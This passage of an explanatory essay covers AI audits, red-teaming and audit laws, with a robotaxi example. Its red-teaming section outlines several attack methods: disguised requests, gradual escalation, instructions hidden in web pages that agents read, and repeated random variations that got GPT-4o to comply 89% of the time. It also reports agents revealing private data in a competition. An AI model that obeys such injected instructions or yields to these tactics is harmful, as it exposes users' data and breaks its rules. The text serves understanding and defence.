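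In one attempt at repair, IBM harmed other people by building a more varied collection of faces from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them. More accurate software also doesn't help someone who objects to the police scanning her face at all. The audit measured accuracy, which was only one of the public's concerns, but campaigners used its results in wider arguments. Amazon shareholders, for example, cited it when they asked the company to stop selling face recognition to the police. In June 2020, during protests about racial equality, IBM left the market, Amazon suspended police use for at least a year, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell to the police until Congress passed a law.

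### How red-teaming works

A developer red-teaming an AI model usually starts with a list of harms, such as help with building a weapon, the theft of private data, or unauthorised payments by an agent. It then gives the model to testers, often before release. They try disguised requests, long conversations that gradually lead up to the harmful request, and instructions hidden in a web page that the agent will read. A person or another language model checks which attempts worked, and the developer uses those to retrain the model or improve its filters.

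The testers may be the developer's own staff, outside specialists in fields like biology or cybersecurity, or a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Casper and colleagues mention OpenAI's Red-Teaming Network and Preparedness Challenge, which invite outside researchers to contribute. Some companies also run public competitions or pay rewards. Tan and colleagues describe red-teaming as manual work by experts. By 2025, however, many red teams also used language models to write and vary attacks, because a program can try thousands overnight.

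In a red-teaming competition that Zou and colleagues described in 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, such as by revealing private data, in 44 realistic settings. More than 60,000 attempts, or about 3%, worked. When the researchers collected strong attacks and tried them on 19 models, nearly all the models broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

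Red-teaming is best at finding failures that only unusual inputs trigger. If a harmful response needs one odd combination of words, a random sample of conversations or an auditor's checklist probably won't include it, but a skilled attacker may find it in an afternoon.

A red team can make many attacks and still cover few kinds of harm, because someone who finds a trick that works has a good reason to reuse it, especially if there is a prize. Tan and colleagues propose to measure coverage against a list of harms drawn from ethical principles. One list they use divides harmful content into hate and harassment, self-inflicted harm, ideological harm and exploitation. With that list, a red team could discover that it had made 5,000 attempts at hate and harassment and none at exploitation. In 2024, Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind got better coverage by telling each tester which rule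 to attack and which topic or group to target.

Testers also disagree about which attacks worked. If a chatbot tells a joke about an ethnic group, one judge may find it harmless and another demeaning. Weidinger and colleagues asked members of the targeted groups to judge such answers and found that these judges were more sensitive to harm than others. Where two judges disagreed, a third person read their reasons and made a further judgement. A red team that takes a majority vote can lose the targeted group's view, as can happen with ratings of toxic comments.

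A successful attack is weak evidence about ordinary use, partly because attackers try so many times. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues showed this by making small random changes to harmful requests, such as odd capital letters, and sending them again. With 10,000 variations of each request, they got the model GPT-4o to comply with 89% of the requests. Suppose each variation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. Against the same model, the attack would almost always fail on a single try, work about 26% of the time within 300 tries, and almost certainly work within 10,000. Chouldechova and other researchers have argued that many comparisons of attack success rates are invalid because the rates measure different things.

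Ordinary users don't send the kinds of requests red-teamers do, so, as with a guided search, the share of attempts that succeed isn't a failure rate for normal use. Successful attacks still matter if the concern is a determined criminal, who can keep trying until something works. But finding out how a chatbot treats its normal customers requires a different test, because a chatbot could resist every attack and still give worse advice about benefits to people who write in imperfect English.

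### Audit duties in 2026

Several laws already require audits or assessments of automated systems. Cen and Alur compare seven, one of which is only a proposal. Canada's federal agencies must answer 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation before they use an automated decision system. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act provides for a "conformity assessment", which the provider may carry out itself in some cases.

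Illinois has gone further with the developers of the most powerful models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires them to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. It covers companies that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of these companies, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

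The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The Digital Services Act bars a firm from auditing the same company for more than ten years in a row, but the Illinois audit rules set no such limit.

The auditor gets much better access than the heart patient could expect. The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within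 30 days. The public can't get the full version from the state through a freedom-of-information request.

The audit's scope is narrow, however. The act addresses catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An agent that buys one patient a train ticket without asking is well outside this. The developer also writes the safety framework it must follow, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. The act lists the topics the framework must cover but leaves much of the content to the developer. A developer that set a lax threshold and kept to it might therefore pass the audit.

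The audit rules give affected people no say in what the auditor checks. Members of the public can report a serious incident to the state, but officials "may" review those reports, whereas they must review reports from developers.

The act calls for auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Casper and colleagues found in early 2024 that no norms for AI audits were widely accepted, so the value of these audits will depend partly on which standards the profession agrees on by 2028.

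California's AB 1405 is a bill regulating AI auditors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) summarises the July 2025 version, under which the state's Government Operations Agency runs a programme where AI auditors enrol and the public can report their misconduct. The agency expected this to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. According to LegiList's *AB 1405*, the bill also covers conflicts of interest, such as an audit by someone who worked for the company in the previous 12 months, and bars auditors from retaliating against whistleblowers on their staff.

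AB 1405 doesn't itself say what needs an audit. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1405* analyses an earlier version of the bill, in which a "covered audit" is one that another state law requires from an independent auditor. A test that the heart patient runs on her own initiative wouldn't count. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* lists the campaign group Oakland Privacy among the bill's supporters and the industry association TechCA among its opponents. The philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network (2026) supports it together with a companion bill, SB 813. Under AB 1405, the public can complain about a bad auditor, which is useful but doesn't give people a say in what auditors look for.

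On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board. None of these gives the public a say in what the auditor examines. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law.

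Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to hosting embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Evaluators who stay inside a company could follow a model through its development, instead of getting a few days with it at the end. Their independence will depend on who chooses them, who sets their questions and what they may publish.

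Of the laws that Cen and Alur compare, the US Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Congress hasn't passed, comes closest to giving affected people a formal role. It would make businesses consult stakeholders inside and outside the company, but a business could consult people and then ignore them. Cen and Alur point out that the approved researchers who get data under the Digital Services Act can check for things the regulators may not have considered. Someone with a concern still has to persuade a researcher to take it up.

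### Dividing the work on a robotaxi service

Suppose a city has licensed a robotaxi service whose cars have delayed several ambulances. A heart patient and the ambulance crews should start with their own tests, because those tests define what counts as a serious delay. The patient wants the car to clear the way within 10 seconds. A crew might care more about whether it blocks the ambulance doors, where they load the stretcher. A wheelchair user might ask whether it pulls over onto the dropped kerb she uses to cross. The maker and the city could easily have missed the last two concerns.

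In the simulator, the patient finds her 25-second delay beside an empty lane. An auditor with the car's logs can check whether the radio message arrived, and could also settle disputes like the one over the Austin film. The cause may lie outside the software. For example, the car may have asked a remote operator for help and waited 20 seconds because one person was supervising too many cars. The logs might show this, but the simulator wouldn't unless someone had simulated the operators too.

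A red team would look for worse cases of the same fault. It could try two ambulances approaching from opposite directions, a siren that echoes between tall buildings, or a flood of false messages that hides the real one. If the car drives towards an ambulance in one of these scenes, the maker needs to know, however unlikely the scene is.

The three methods may still produce different verdicts. If the maker's own standard allows 30 seconds, the auditor passes the 25-second delay that the patient considers too long, and the red team may find nothing worse in a week of attacks. More testing won't resolve the disagreement, because it is about how long a delay is acceptable.

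The city can resolve it by deciding which limit should apply. If the ambulance service confirms that 10 seconds is reasonable, the city could write that limit into the licence. The next auditor would then have to check the patient's rule, and could use logs the maker would never have shown her.
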